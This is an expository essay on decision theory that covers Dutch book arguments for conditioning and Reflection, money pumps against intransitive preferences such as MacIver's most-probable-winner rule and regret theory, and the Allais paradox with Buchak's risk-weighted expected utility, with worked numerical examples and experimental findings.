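An agent's prices can add up perfectly at every moment and still expose it to a certain loss, because a bookmaker can exploit the way they change. Take the woman who is wondering whether to live on a boat. Her utilities are settled, and for simplicity each extra dollar is worth one unit of utility to her. She is 0.5 confident that the boat is seaworthy. Tomorrow a surveyor will inspect the hull and either pass the boat or fail it, so her credences today cover four possibilities:

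| | Seaworthy | Not seaworthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyor passes the boat | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Surveyor fails the boat | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Let H be the proposition that the boat is seaworthy and E the proposition that the surveyor passes it. Her conditional credence in H given E is her credence in both divided by her credence in E: P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Conditioning is the rule that when she learns E, and nothing more, her new credence in H should be P(H | E). She rules out the possibilities in which E is false and keeps her relative credences in the rest the same. Under this rule, her credence in H will become 0.8 if the surveyor passes the boat and 0.2 if he fails it.

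Suppose instead that she is slow to accept good news. If the surveyor fails the boat, she will condition and move to 0.2 confidence that it is seaworthy, but if he passes it, she will move only to 0.6. She will then be 0.4 confident that it is not seaworthy, so her credences will still be coherent. Her utilities don't prevent this, because they measure how good a year afloat would be, not how far to trust a surveyor.

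### Lewis's bets

David Lewis worked out how a bookmaker could make a sure profit from an agent who revises her beliefs by a rule other than conditional probability. He wrote the argument up in 1972 as a course handout, *Why conditionalize?*. He thought it was already well known but could not find it in print. Paul Teller published it in 1973 with Lewis's permission, and Lewis's own version appeared in 1999.

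The bookmaker proposes three trades, each of which she considers fair when he proposes it:

1. Today she pays 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the boat is seaworthy. If the surveyor fails the boat, the bookmaker cancels the ticket and refunds the 80 cents.
2. Today she also pays 10 cents for a side bet that pays 20 cents if the surveyor passes the boat.
3. If the surveyor passes the boat, she sells the first ticket back tomorrow for 60 cents.

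| | Buys ticket | Refund or resale | Buys side bet | Side bet pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyor passes the boat | −0.80 | +0.60 | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Surveyor fails the boat | −0.80 | +0.80 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

She loses 10 cents whatever the boat's condition, because she no longer holds the ticket by the time anyone finds out.

The price of the first ticket follows from her credences today. She has a 0.4 chance of gaining 20 cents and a 0.1 chance of losing 80, so her expected gain is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy builds the same ticket out of two ordinary ones that cost 40 cents each. One pays $1 if the boat passes and is seaworthy, and the other pays 80 cents if the boat fails. Without the side bet, she would lose 20 cents if the surveyor passed the boat and break even if he failed it. The side bet spreads that loss so that she loses money in both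 cases.

In general, the sure loss on a $1 ticket is P(E) times the gap between P(H | E) and the credence she will adopt, here 0.5 × 0.2, or $0.10. If she planned to overreact and move her credence to 0.9, the bookmaker would take the other side of each bet.

### Agents that condition

Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, that no bookmaker can make such a book against a coherent agent who conditions. Suppose that tomorrow she accepts a bet that is fair by her new credences. Conditioning preserves the proportions among her credences in the possibilities that remain, so the bet also has an expected value of zero by today's credences. Today's and tomorrow's bets together therefore have an expected value of zero today, so they cannot lose in every case.

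Hellman and Pintér (2024), in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, prove that when there are finitely many possibilities, an agent is open to a sure loss exactly when its present credences are not a weighted average of the credences it might have after learning. The slow sailor's credences are not such an average. Her credence in a pass is 0.5, so the credences she would have after a pass must get a weight of 0.5. That makes the average for "passes and seaworthy" 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, but her credence in it today is 0.4. Hellman and Pintér also show that an agent can be open to a sure loss even if each present credence lies between the possible later ones. For example, the sailor's credence of 0.5 in a seaworthy boat lies between 0.2 and 0.6, but she is still open to a sure loss.

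The converse holds only if the things the agent might learn exclude each other and cover every case. J. Dmitri Gallow showed that when they overlap, an agent can condition and still lose. Suppose two surveyors inspect the boat, at least one passes it, and the sailor thinks it equally likely that only the first did, only the second did, or both did. A friend will tell her the name of one surveyor who passed it. If she hears that the first surveyor passed it and conditions on that, her credence that both did rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The same happens if she hears about the second. So a bookmaker can buy a $1 ticket on "both" from her today for 33 cents and sell it back to her tomorrow for 50 cents.

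She would be safe if she conditioned on what her friend said, since he names only one surveyor. If he picks at random when both have passed the boat, her credence stays at 1/3. So the protection depends on describing the evidence correctly as well as following the rule.

Conditioning on E also requires a credence in E above zero, because the ratio that defines conditional probability is otherwise undefined. Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* uses a more general theory of conditional probability to extend both results to many cases where that credence is zero.

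### The largest sure loss

Lewis's argument puts no limit on the loss, because the bookmaker can choose the stakes. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates the largest sure loss when the agent can't bet more than it could pay. This loss depends on how far the agent's current probabilities for some target are from the average of the probabilities it expects to have after one update. If D is the total variation distance between the two, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, a bookmaker can be certain of taking at most D/(1+D) of the agent's initial wealth.

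The sailor's credence that the boat is seaworthy is 0.5, and her expected later credence is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. So D is 0.1, and the largest sure loss is 0.1/1.1, or 1/11 of her wealth.

Suppose she starts with $1.10. She pays 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the boat is seaworthy. She also sells the bookmaker, for 40 cents, a promise to pay him tomorrow whatever she then thinks that ticket is worth. That will be 60 cents after a pass and 20 cents after a fail. She now has $1.00. Tomorrow she pays what she promised and gets the same amount back by selling him a matching ticket. The two tickets cancel, so she still has $1.00 and has lost 10 cents, 1/11 of what she started with.

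The result assumes that the agent will buy or sell any contract at its expected payoff, and that its wealth always covers the largest possible payments on everything it has sold, without counting anything it holds that might offset them. After selling the matching ticket, the sailor has $1.00 and may owe $1.00, so the stakes can't go any higher.

No other set of trades produces a larger sure loss. Let L be the sure loss as a fraction of initial wealth. At the start, the agent trades contracts on the target. Every trade is fair when the agent makes it, so the loss can come only from the disagreement between its present and expected later valuations of those contracts. That disagreement is at most D times the gap between the contracts' best and worst payoffs, and the limit on liabilities keeps this gap to at most 1 − L. So L ≤ D(1 − L), and therefore L ≤ D/(1+D). Even when D is 1, its highest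 possible value, the sure loss is at most half of the agent's initial wealth.

However, D depends on the chosen target. If the sailor also underreacted to bad news and moved to 0.4 after a fail, her expected later credence in a seaworthy boat would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as her credence today, so D would be 0. Lewis's bets would still work, because he cancels the main one if the boat fails. Detecting the fault would require a target such as "passes and seaworthy", for which D is 0.1.

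The loss is also a poor guide to how much harm the inconsistency does outside betting. Reason and colleagues study machine-learning models, most of which don't update by exact conditioning. They find that the inconsistency can change which data a model collects, but that the resulting harm depends mainly on how accurate the model's predictions are.

### What the bookmaker has to know

A bookmaker who offers all his bets at one time needs to know only the agent's present credences. Lewis's bookmaker must also learn the surveyor's verdict when the sailor does, and know today whether her new credence will be above or below her conditional credence, as Rescorla points out in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. If he is wrong and she moves to 0.8, she sells the ticket back for what she paid and gains 10 cents if the boat passes. But if she has a settled rule, she knows everything he knows,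 so he isn't exploiting any private information.

An agent with no settled rule is harder to exploit. Bas van Fraassen observed that the bookmaker has no guaranteed profit unless the agent is committed in advance to a particular departure from conditioning. If she hears the verdict, thinks it over and arrives at a probability of 0.6, she has followed no plan that the bookmaker could have used. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018), a post on the blog M-Phi, accordingly treats conditioning as a requirement on plans for updating. The argument therefore applies only to agents who have such a plan, and it gives no reason to have one.

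Even without a rule, she can still face a sure loss. Suppose she is 0.5 confident that she would move to 0.6 after a pass, and does not treat her own reaction as evidence about the boat. The bookmaker can offer Lewis's bets again, replacing "the surveyor passes the boat" with "the surveyor passes the boat and she moves to 0.6". Her credence in that is 0.25, so the 20-cent side bet now costs 5 cents, and she loses 5 cents in every case. To avoid this loss, she would need to have no definite credence about how she will react.

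Lewis also assumed that whatever the agent learns is true. Suppose she and the bookmaker both misread the report and think the boat failed the survey when it passed. He doesn't offer to buy the ticket back, so if the boat is seaworthy she gains 20 cents on the ticket and 10 on the side bet. Rescorla's *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022) removes the assumption. The bookmaker now offers 60 cents for the ticket whatever they both believe, but the resale is void if the surveyor really failed the boat. If she thinks it failed, she expects the resale to be void and has no reason to refuse. She then loses 10 cents in every case, even when both are mistaken. Rescorla also proves that agents that condition remain safe under these terms.

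### Refusing the first bet

A sailor who knows her own rule can foresee that she will sell for 60 cents what she is about to buy for 80. Patrick Maher, drawing on Isaac Levi, argued that she will therefore refuse the first ticket and lose nothing. Skyrms (2016) replies in *A mistake in dynamic coherence arguments?* that the classical arguments contain no formal mistake. That seems right about the theorem, which concerns bets that are fair by the agent's credences when the bookmaker offers them. But Maher's objection does show that we can't predict from the theorem that she will lose money.

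Refusing the first ticket can mean passing up a bet she considers favorable. Suppose the bookmaker offers it for 75 cents, which gives her an expected profit of 2.5 cents by her present credences. If she expects him back tomorrow, she must still turn it down, because she would then sell it for 60. An agent that conditions could accept it. Foresight also protects her only if she knows that the second offer is coming.

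So the fault is in her plan, whether or not she bets. She has already decided what she will think of the boat if it passes, and that differs from what she now thinks of it on the supposition that it passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension, but one that is less like a contradiction than a violation of the laws of probability is. The rain agent put two values on the same dollar at the same time, whereas the sailor has one credence now and expects to have the other later.

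### Foreseeable changes of mind

The same kind of Dutch book can be made against people who seem to have done nothing wrong. In 1984 van Fraassen used one to defend a principle he named Reflection, which requires an agent's credence in H today, conditional on its later credence in H being r, to equal r.

An example from William Talbott makes this hard to accept. A woman ate spaghetti last night and is 0.99 confident that she did. She eats it about one night in ten, so once she forgets this dinner, she will be only 0.1 confident that she had spaghetti on that date. If she is sure she will forget within a year, a bookmaker can sell her a ticket that pays $1 if she ate spaghetti last night for 99 cents today and buy it back next year for 10 cents, so she loses 89 cents. But to satisfy Reflection, she would have to lower her credence to 0.1 now, while she clearly remembers the meal.

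Christopher Hitchcock replies that a Dutch book counts against an agent only if the bookmaker needs no information that the agent lacks. A book against an agent who forgets may therefore not count, because next year the bookmaker may have to remember something that she doesn't. A book does count against the man in David Christensen's example, who has taken a drug that in an hour will make him believe he can fly. The drug leaves his memory intact, so he knows as much as the bookmaker does.

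R. A. Briggs instead asks whether the agent would lose on the bets even if the agent's credences were different. Someone who plans not to condition would still lose, which Briggs counts as incoherence, while someone who violates Reflection would not, which Briggs counts as mere self-doubt. Anna Mahtani objects in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012) that this test misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Her own test, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, is whether the agent would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. By that test, the Dutch book argument for the laws of probability succeeds and the one for Reflection fails, but whether there is a good one for conditioning remains open.

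Rescorla questions whether violating Reflection leads to a sure loss. Van Fraassen's bookmaker has to buy the ticket back exactly when the agent's later credence is r. If he misjudges that credence and doesn't buy it back, the agent keeps the ticket and may win. If such mistakes are possible, a coherent agent that always conditions is safe from a sure loss even if it violates Reflection. The proof covers only agents that become certain of something new and condition on it. Rescorla sets memory loss aside, so the proof doesn't show that the spaghetti eater is safe.

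Simon Huttegger accepts that violating Reflection departs from ideal consistency, but argues that doing so may be the most rational option in bad circumstances. This view fits the spaghetti case best. The woman is right to trust her memory today and can't be blamed for losing it, but she will still be 89 cents poorer if she sells the ticket next year.

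## Choosing whatever is more likely to turn out better

An agent with coherent credences and a sound plan for revising them still needs a rule for choosing between gambles. The expected utility rule averages the utilities. Another rule is to take whichever gamble will probably turn out better. In a 2013 blog post, *Value functions lead to non-transitive preferences*, MacIver argued that anyone with a real-valued utility function should choose this way. His rule is to prefer gamble A to gamble B if A is more likely to beat B than B is to beat A: P(u(A) > u(B)) > P(u(B) > u(A)). He stressed that an option you expect to give you a higher value does not necessarily have a higher expected value.

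Suppose one option has a utility of 1 for certain, and another has a 0.51 chance of 0 and a 0.49 chance of 1,000. The second has an expected utility of 490, but an agent following MacIver's rule picks the first, because it will turn out better 51 per cent of the time. The agent would still pick the first if the 1,000 were a million.

The rule is an odd one for someone who takes utilities literally, because it uses only the order of the outcomes. An ordinalist like Pareto could follow it just as easily. After a conversation with Paul Crowley, MacIver added a note that he did not think his argument obviously wrong but found it "less obviously right". Still, an agent with a utility function can follow the rule.

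### Three gambles in a circle

Each of these gambles has three equally likely results, measured in utility, and the gambles are independent of each other:

| Gamble | Possible utilities | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A beats B in 5 of the 9 equally likely combinations, because its 9 beats all three of B's results and its 2 and 4 each beat B's 1. B also beats C in 5 of 9, because its 8 beats everything in C and its 6 beats 3 and 5. But C beats A in 5 of 9, because its 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4, and its 3 beats 2. Someone who follows MacIver's rule therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. His own proof assigns nine outcomes of different value to the sides of non-transitive dice, which beat each other in a circle in the same way.

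This can happen even though utilities are ordered. If someone plays all three gambles at once, there are 27 possible combinations of results, and in each one the utilities rank the gambles from best to worst. MacIver's rule in effect gives each combination one vote and follows the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A, even if every voter ranks the options consistently.

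*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) traces the puzzle to a 1959 paper by Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła. If three gambles A, B and C are independent, A can be likely to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. The smallest of these three probabilities can reach (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8 per cent, but no higher.

Butler and Pogrebna think the rule can be reasonable. They imagine someone who earns a reward if the portfolio she picks outperforms the alternative. One portfolio pays $3 million for sure, another pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, and a third pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. Her best choices from the three pairs form a cycle. But she cares about the reward, and each portfolio's chance of winning it depends on the alternative. If we describe the outcomes in terms of the reward, she is maximising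 expected utility, so the example doesn't support the rule for someone who cares about how much the portfolio pays.

An agent with circular preferences is open to a money pump. Suppose she starts with A, and each trade costs a fee that lowers her utility by 0.1 whatever the result:

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Chance that what she receives turns out better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C − 0.1 | 5/9 |
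| 2 | C − 0.1 | B − 0.2 | 5/9 |
| 3 | B − 0.2 | A − 0.3 | 5/9 |

Each trade seems sensible on its own, but she ends with A − 0.3 after starting with A, a swap she would refuse if someone proposed it directly. Any fee below 1 would work, because the utilities are whole numbers and a fee that small never turns a winning result into a losing one. According to *Dominance and transitivity* (2023), the rule can violate transitivity but never dominance.

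MacIver anticipated the reply that expected value should come first and the chance of doing better should only break ties. An agent who follows this amended rule still has circular preferences between A, B and C, because all three have an expected utility of 5. But she will not pay to act on them, because any fee would take the new gamble's expected utility below 5.

### Regret

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory (1982) produces circular preferences for a more familiar reason. Each outcome has its own utility, as on the literal reading, but someone choosing between two options also anticipates regret if the other option would have turned out better, and pleasure if it would have turned out worse.

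In *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) use a general form of the theory. A function Ψ(x, y) measures how strongly getting x instead of y counts in favour of an option. The agent prefers A to B if Σ pⱼ · Ψ(aⱼ, bⱼ) is positive, where pⱼ is the probability of state j, and aⱼ and bⱼ are what A and B yield in that state. Ψ(y, x) is always −Ψ(x, y), so an advantage for one option is an equal disadvantage for the other.

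This is a theory of regret because it also requires Ψ(x, z) to be greater than Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z) whenever x is better than y and y is better than z. A large gap therefore counts for more than the sum of the smaller gaps that make it up. For example, if Ψ squares the difference in utility and keeps its sign, a gap of 2 counts as 4, while two gaps of 1 count as 2 in total.

Suppose someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be red, green or blue, and the three options have these utilities:

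| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Y is worse than X by 1 on red and by 1 on green, but better by 2 on blue. With squared differences, Y's score against X is −1 − 1 + 4 = 2 (before multiplying by the probability of 1/3), so the agent prefers Y. By the same calculation, she prefers Z to Y and X to Z. All three options offer the same utilities with the same probabilities, so an agent who maximizes expected utility would be indifferent between them.

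MacIver's rule also ranks the options in a circle here, but in the opposite direction. It ranks X above Y because X is better on two colours out of three. Both rules take the difference in utility in each state, raise its size to some power, restore the sign, and average the results. A power of 1 gives the expected utility rule. The regret rule above uses a power of 2, which exaggerates large differences. MacIver's rule uses a power of 0, which counts every difference equally. Psychologists call these additive difference models. The agent can have the same real utilities in all of them, but only the expected utility rule guarantees that she won't choose in circles.

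### Do people choose in circles?

Loomes and colleagues wanted to know whether regret could explain preference reversals, so they asked people to choose between gambles but never to price them. They randomly assigned 200 people to two groups of 100. Each person answered 20 questions, 15 of which covered every pair within each of five sets of three gambles.

In one set, the options were a 30 per cent chance of £18 (the long shot), a 60 per cent chance of £8 (the safer bet) and £4 for certain (the sure sum). Regret theory allows people to prefer the safer bet to the long shot, the sure sum to the safer bet, and the long shot to the sure sum. Missing out on £18 for the sake of £4 would be especially painful, which makes the long shot more attractive in the last comparison. For these sets of gambles, the theory rules out a cycle in the opposite direction.

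The experimenters tried to discourage careless answers. They usually put all three questions about a set on one sheet, and people could revise their choices before handing them in. Each person held a sealed envelope containing a ticket with a number from 1 to 100. At the end they rolled a twenty-sided die to select one question, and the number on the ticket determined how much their chosen gamble paid.

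In the set just described, 16 of 100 people made the circle that regret theory allows and 2 made the opposite one. Across the ten sets, between 14 and 29 per cent of responses were circular, and the predicted direction was more common in every set. Of the 200 people, 98 made only predicted circles, 19 made only opposite ones, 11 made both, and 72 made none. If mistakes were equally likely to produce either circle, the chance of a result this lopsided would be less than 1 in 10 trillion.

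But mistakes may produce one circle more often than the other. The most common ranking in that set, which 42 people gave, put the sure sum first, the safer bet second and the long shot last. Someone with this ranking makes the predicted circle if she slips once, by choosing the long shot over the sure sum, but she would have to slip twice to make the other circle. Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated the experiment in 1993 and found that transitive preferences with random errors could explain the choices.

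How experimenters display the gambles might also matter. People may give a prize more weight when a table splits its probability between two columns than when it appears in one, so the same gamble could look better in one comparison than in another. Humphrey argues that this event-splitting effect best explains why circular choices in later data from Starmer and Sugden depended on how the problem was presented.

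In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined more than 20 studies of people and animals and concluded that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences.

Butler and Pogrebna then designed gambles for which MacIver's rule, known in psychology as the most probable winner model, would usually predict circles. Each of their 100 students chose between every pair of gambles in 11 sets, then repeated the choices later. One set contained a 2/3 chance of £15 and £3 otherwise, a sure £10, and a 1/3 chance of £27 and £5 otherwise. About 60 per cent of the students chose in a circle each time. According to Butler and Pogrebna, random errors around a fixed transitive ranking can produce circles in at most 25 per cent of cases, and a ranking that changes at random in at most 8/27, or about 30 per cent.

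Across the ten sets designed for this purpose, 26.5 per cent of responses were circular. In 366 cases out of 1,000, a student made the same three choices both times, and 117 of those repeated patterns were circular. The students who answered most consistently gave more circular responses than the others, which is hard to explain if those responses were mistakes.

Most of these circles, however, ran in the opposite direction to the one MacIver's rule predicts. His rule would have students choose the safer bet over the sure £10, the sure £10 over the long shot, and the long shot over the safer bet. On average, 19 per cent of responses formed the reverse circle, which regret theory predicts, and only 7 per cent followed MacIver's rule.

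Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objected to some of their tests because majorities in a group can form a circle even if every member's preferences are transitive, as in Condorcet's paradox. His model assumes that each person has a true pattern of preferences and makes errors at a rate that can differ between choices. Someone who answers the same question differently the second time must have made at least one error, so repeating questions lets researchers estimate the error rates separately from the preferences.

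He found convincing evidence of circular preferences in three of the 11 sets, all in the direction regret theory predicts. In the set with the £27 prize, he estimated that 51 per cent of the students truly had circular preferences, though his model fitted that set poorly. He also found significant violations of the most probable winner model in every set. These results don't establish regret theory, because people in his earlier experiments violated another condition that it and other additive difference models imply. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that the reanalysis generally supported the original evidence, and that he and Pogrebna had taken no position on which way the circles would go.

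In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) then used the same kind of gambles with 22 people, who faced each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Most made choices consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least part of the time.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to separate preferences from errors. People choose more slowly and less reliably when they are close to indifferent, so a circle that comes from errors should normally contain a slow choice. In two existing datasets, participants' usual choices formed circles in about 21 and 15 per cent of the possible cases. Every choice was fast in 54 per cent of the circles in the first dataset and 90 per cent of those in the second. Using a stricter version of this test, they conclude that a substantial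 proportion of the violations cannot be explained by any model of transitive preferences with errors.

So some people probably have circular preferences between some gambles, but few of them seem to form those preferences by choosing whatever is more likely to turn out better. The experiments also can't show whether such people would keep paying to trade, because nobody offered them the series of trades that makes up a money pump.

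### Looking ahead

The money pump above works only if the agent takes each offer without thinking about the next. Decision theorists distinguish three ways of making a series of choices. A naive chooser ignores her later preferences. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and takes it into account now. A resolute chooser makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, even if she later prefers something else.

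In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) divides the first group further. A myopic chooser treats every offer as if it were the last. A chooser he calls naive looks at the whole series of offers and plans for a result she finds acceptable, without asking whether she will keep to the plan. She can lose too, because she might plan to make two trades and stop at B, then find when she gets there that she would rather pay for A.

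A sophisticated chooser who knows about all three trades works backwards from the last one:

- At the third trade, she would swap B − 0.2 for A − 0.3.
- At the second, accepting would therefore leave her with A − 0.3. She prefers to keep C − 0.1, so she would refuse.
- At the first, accepting would therefore leave her with C − 0.1, which she prefers to A. She accepts.

She trades once and stops. She has paid 0.1, but she got a gamble she prefers to her original one, so she hasn't paid for something she could have kept for free. Frederic Schick made this objection in 1986, in the paper where he also questioned adding up the values of separate bets. The objection defeats the standard money pump because, as with Dutch books, a loss that depends on the agent's ignorance doesn't necessarily show that she is irrational.

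Gustafsson's reply is a different series of offers, which he developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz and calls the Upfront Money Pump. The agent holds A, and the exploiter tells her everything in advance. He will make up to three offers, and stop as soon as she accepts one:

1. She can pay 0.1 and keep A.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B without a fee.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C without a fee.

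If she refuses all three offers, she keeps A and pays nothing. But she prefers C to A, so she would accept the third offer. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting C, and since she prefers B to C, she would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting B. A − 0.1 can turn out to be worth 1.9, 3.9 or 8.9, so it still beats B with probability 5/9. She therefore pays at once, because of the same foresight that saved her from the standard pump.

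*Why MEU?*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, repairs the argument in a similar way. It points out that the argument is about an agent who follows one course of action when refusing every offer was certain to leave her better off, and isn't really about money.

### What the repaired pump assumes

The agent must know the whole series of offers, and her preferences must stay the same throughout. She must also be willing to pay something to get what she prefers. Someone who follows MacIver's amended rule, which puts expected value first, fails this last condition because she prefers A to B, but not A minus a fee to B, however small the fee. Gustafsson assumes that a rational agent's preference for one option over another always has some margin, so he would count her as irrational for a different reason. That reason seems less compelling than a sure loss, since she never pays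 anything.

Working backwards normally requires an assumption about what the agent would do after making a mistake. But an agent who has just acted irrationally may have little reason to trust herself to act rationally at the next step. Gustafsson designed the Upfront Money Pump to avoid this problem. It requires the agent to be rational, and to trust herself to be rational, only at points she can reach without an irrational choice.

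He proves this by contradiction. Suppose she could rationally refuse both the first two offers. She would then reach the third offer still rational and would take C. Knowing this at the second offer, she should have taken B, so refusing it was irrational. Now suppose she could rationally refuse only the first. She would then take B at the second offer, and knowing this, she should have paid 0.1 to keep A. So refusing the first offer is irrational as well.

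The amount can be much larger than 0.1. Gustafsson gets the agent to pay more than $1,000,000 to keep A by making the series of offers longer, provided that the agent's preferences stay the same when the same small sum is added to every option. MacIver's rule meets that condition if we measure the sum in utility, because adding the same amount to two results never changes which is higher.

One objection is that the agent does nothing wrong by paying, because she can't make her later self refuse C and so can't get A for free. Gustafsson agrees that paying is reasonable given her preferences, but says the argument is against those preferences, which are the only reason she can't get A for free.

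Brian Hedden compares such an agent with the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Hedden argues that if the players aren't irrational, a person whose earlier and later selves together produce a loss need not be irrational either. Gustafsson replies that the players lose because they want different things, whereas the agent's preferences are the same at every stage.

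Another objection is that "A with a fee, when I could have kept it for free" is a different outcome from "A with a fee", and the agent may prefer B to the first. Gustafsson answers that if we could always redescribe outcomes this way, no series of choices would ever count as inconsistent. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them.

That leaves more room to defend someone who chooses by regret. If it is reasonable to mind having passed up a better result, then "£4 when I could have had £18" is worse than "£4 when I could have had £8", and her preferences don't form a circle over a single set of outcomes. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, also defends some intransitive preferences as rational, partly because he thinks choice is essentially comparative. MacIver's argument can't be defended this way, because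 he starts with a value for each state of the world that is supposed to include everything the agent cares about.

### Sticking to a plan

The agent's remaining escape is to be resolute, by deciding at the start to refuse all three offers and sticking to that plan. Her preferences don't make any plan best, because for each of A, B and C there is another result she prefers. But they do rule out planning to pay, since she prefers A both to A − 0.1 and to anything she likes less than A − 0.1.

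To accept this escape, we have to give up another of Gustafsson's assumptions, that the right choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still get from there. When the third offer comes, she can only get A or C. Someone who began with just those two options and the same preferences would take C, but the resolute agent must keep A because of a plan she made when she had other options.

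Gustafsson rejects resolute choice as a defence of circular preferences, but it does show that such preferences don't make a loss inevitable. The agent keeps her money only by turning down a free swap that she ought to accept under MacIver's rule, so neither that rule nor her utility function protects her.

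## Weighting probabilities unevenly: the Allais choices

MacIver's rule leads to circular preferences because it ignores how much better one result is than another. But an agent can take the sizes of her utilities into account, never prefer in a circle, and still pay for nothing because of how she weighs probabilities. The standard example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who presented it at a conference in 1952 and published it the next year. It involves four gambles, which we can picture as a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets:

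| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| 1B | nothing | $5m | $1m |
| 2A | $1m | $1m | nothing |
| 2B | nothing | $5m | nothing |

1A is a certain $1m, and 1B is an 89 per cent chance of $1m, a 10 per cent chance of $5m and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. 2A is an 11 per cent chance of $1m, and 2B is a 10 per cent chance of $5m. Many people prefer 1A to 1B, because they don't want to risk losing a sure million. They also prefer 2B to 2A, because they will probably win nothing either way and $5m is much more than $1m. Together, these preferences are the Allais choices.

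Independence forbids the Allais choices. In each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble the person picks, so they shouldn't affect the choice. Without those tickets, the two pairs of gambles are identical.

No utility function fits both preferences under the expected utility rule. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1m and $5m. Someone who prefers 1A to 1B must have

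u(1) > 0.89·u(1) + 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0), so 0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).

Someone who prefers 2B to 2A must have

0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0), so 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1).

These contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. So someone who makes the Allais choices has no utility function on the constructed reading. On the literal reading she can have one, but she must be combining it with her credences in some other way.

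### How often people make these choices

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version with smaller, hypothetical prizes, in which the sure sum was 2,400 Israeli pounds and the top prize 2,500. Sixty-one per cent made the choices corresponding to 1A and 2B.

The pattern does not appear reliably. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called it "a fragile empirical finding". It is likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one (as in Kahneman and Tversky's version), and when experimenters present each gamble as a single list of probabilities rather than in stages. When experimenters split the probability equally between outcomes, the pattern is likely to reverse, so that people tend to take the risk in the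 first choice and play safe in the second. Blavatskyy (2013), in *The reverse Allais paradox*, reports an experiment in which reversed choices significantly outnumbered the usual ones. Experience may also matter, since John List and Michael Haigh found in 2005 that professional traders made inconsistent choices of this kind less often than students did.

People who make the Allais choices may be seeking certainty or avoiding the chance of winning nothing, since 1A is the only one of the four gambles that is certain and the only one that can't pay nothing. A third pair of gambles separates these explanations. Suppose tickets 12 to 100 pay $8m in both gambles, and the other tickets pay as before. Neither gamble is now certain, so someone who still prefers the one that always pays at least $1m is avoiding the chance of nothing. Laboratory experiments that added a pair like this found clear evidence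 that people avoid winning nothing, and little or no evidence that they value certainty itself.

Some people withdraw their Allais choices once they see the conflict, as we might expect if the choices are mistakes, but others stand by them. Savage made the Allais choices at first, then set out the gambles as lottery tickets and decided that preferring 2B had been an error. But when Paul Slovic and Tversky gave students written arguments for both sides in 1974, most of those who had made the Allais choices kept them. In a 2022 experiment, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first asked people which axioms they wanted their decisions to follow, and later pointed out where their choices between lotteries broke those axioms. Many people then changed their choices to fit. Perhaps people are more willing to correct a choice when they have already endorsed the rule it breaks.

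### A rule that produces them

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, describes a rule for people who stand by them. It values a gamble by starting from its worst result and adding each possible improvement, as the expected utility rule can also do. The expected utility rule multiplies each improvement by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak's rule multiplies it by a function r of that probability. If the outcomes from worst to best are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or better, the gamble's risk-weighted value is

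u(x₁) + r(p₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function r gives 0 for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1, and it never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, this is the expected utility rule. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 1/4. Someone who used this r and valued every dollar equally would value an even chance of $100 at $25.

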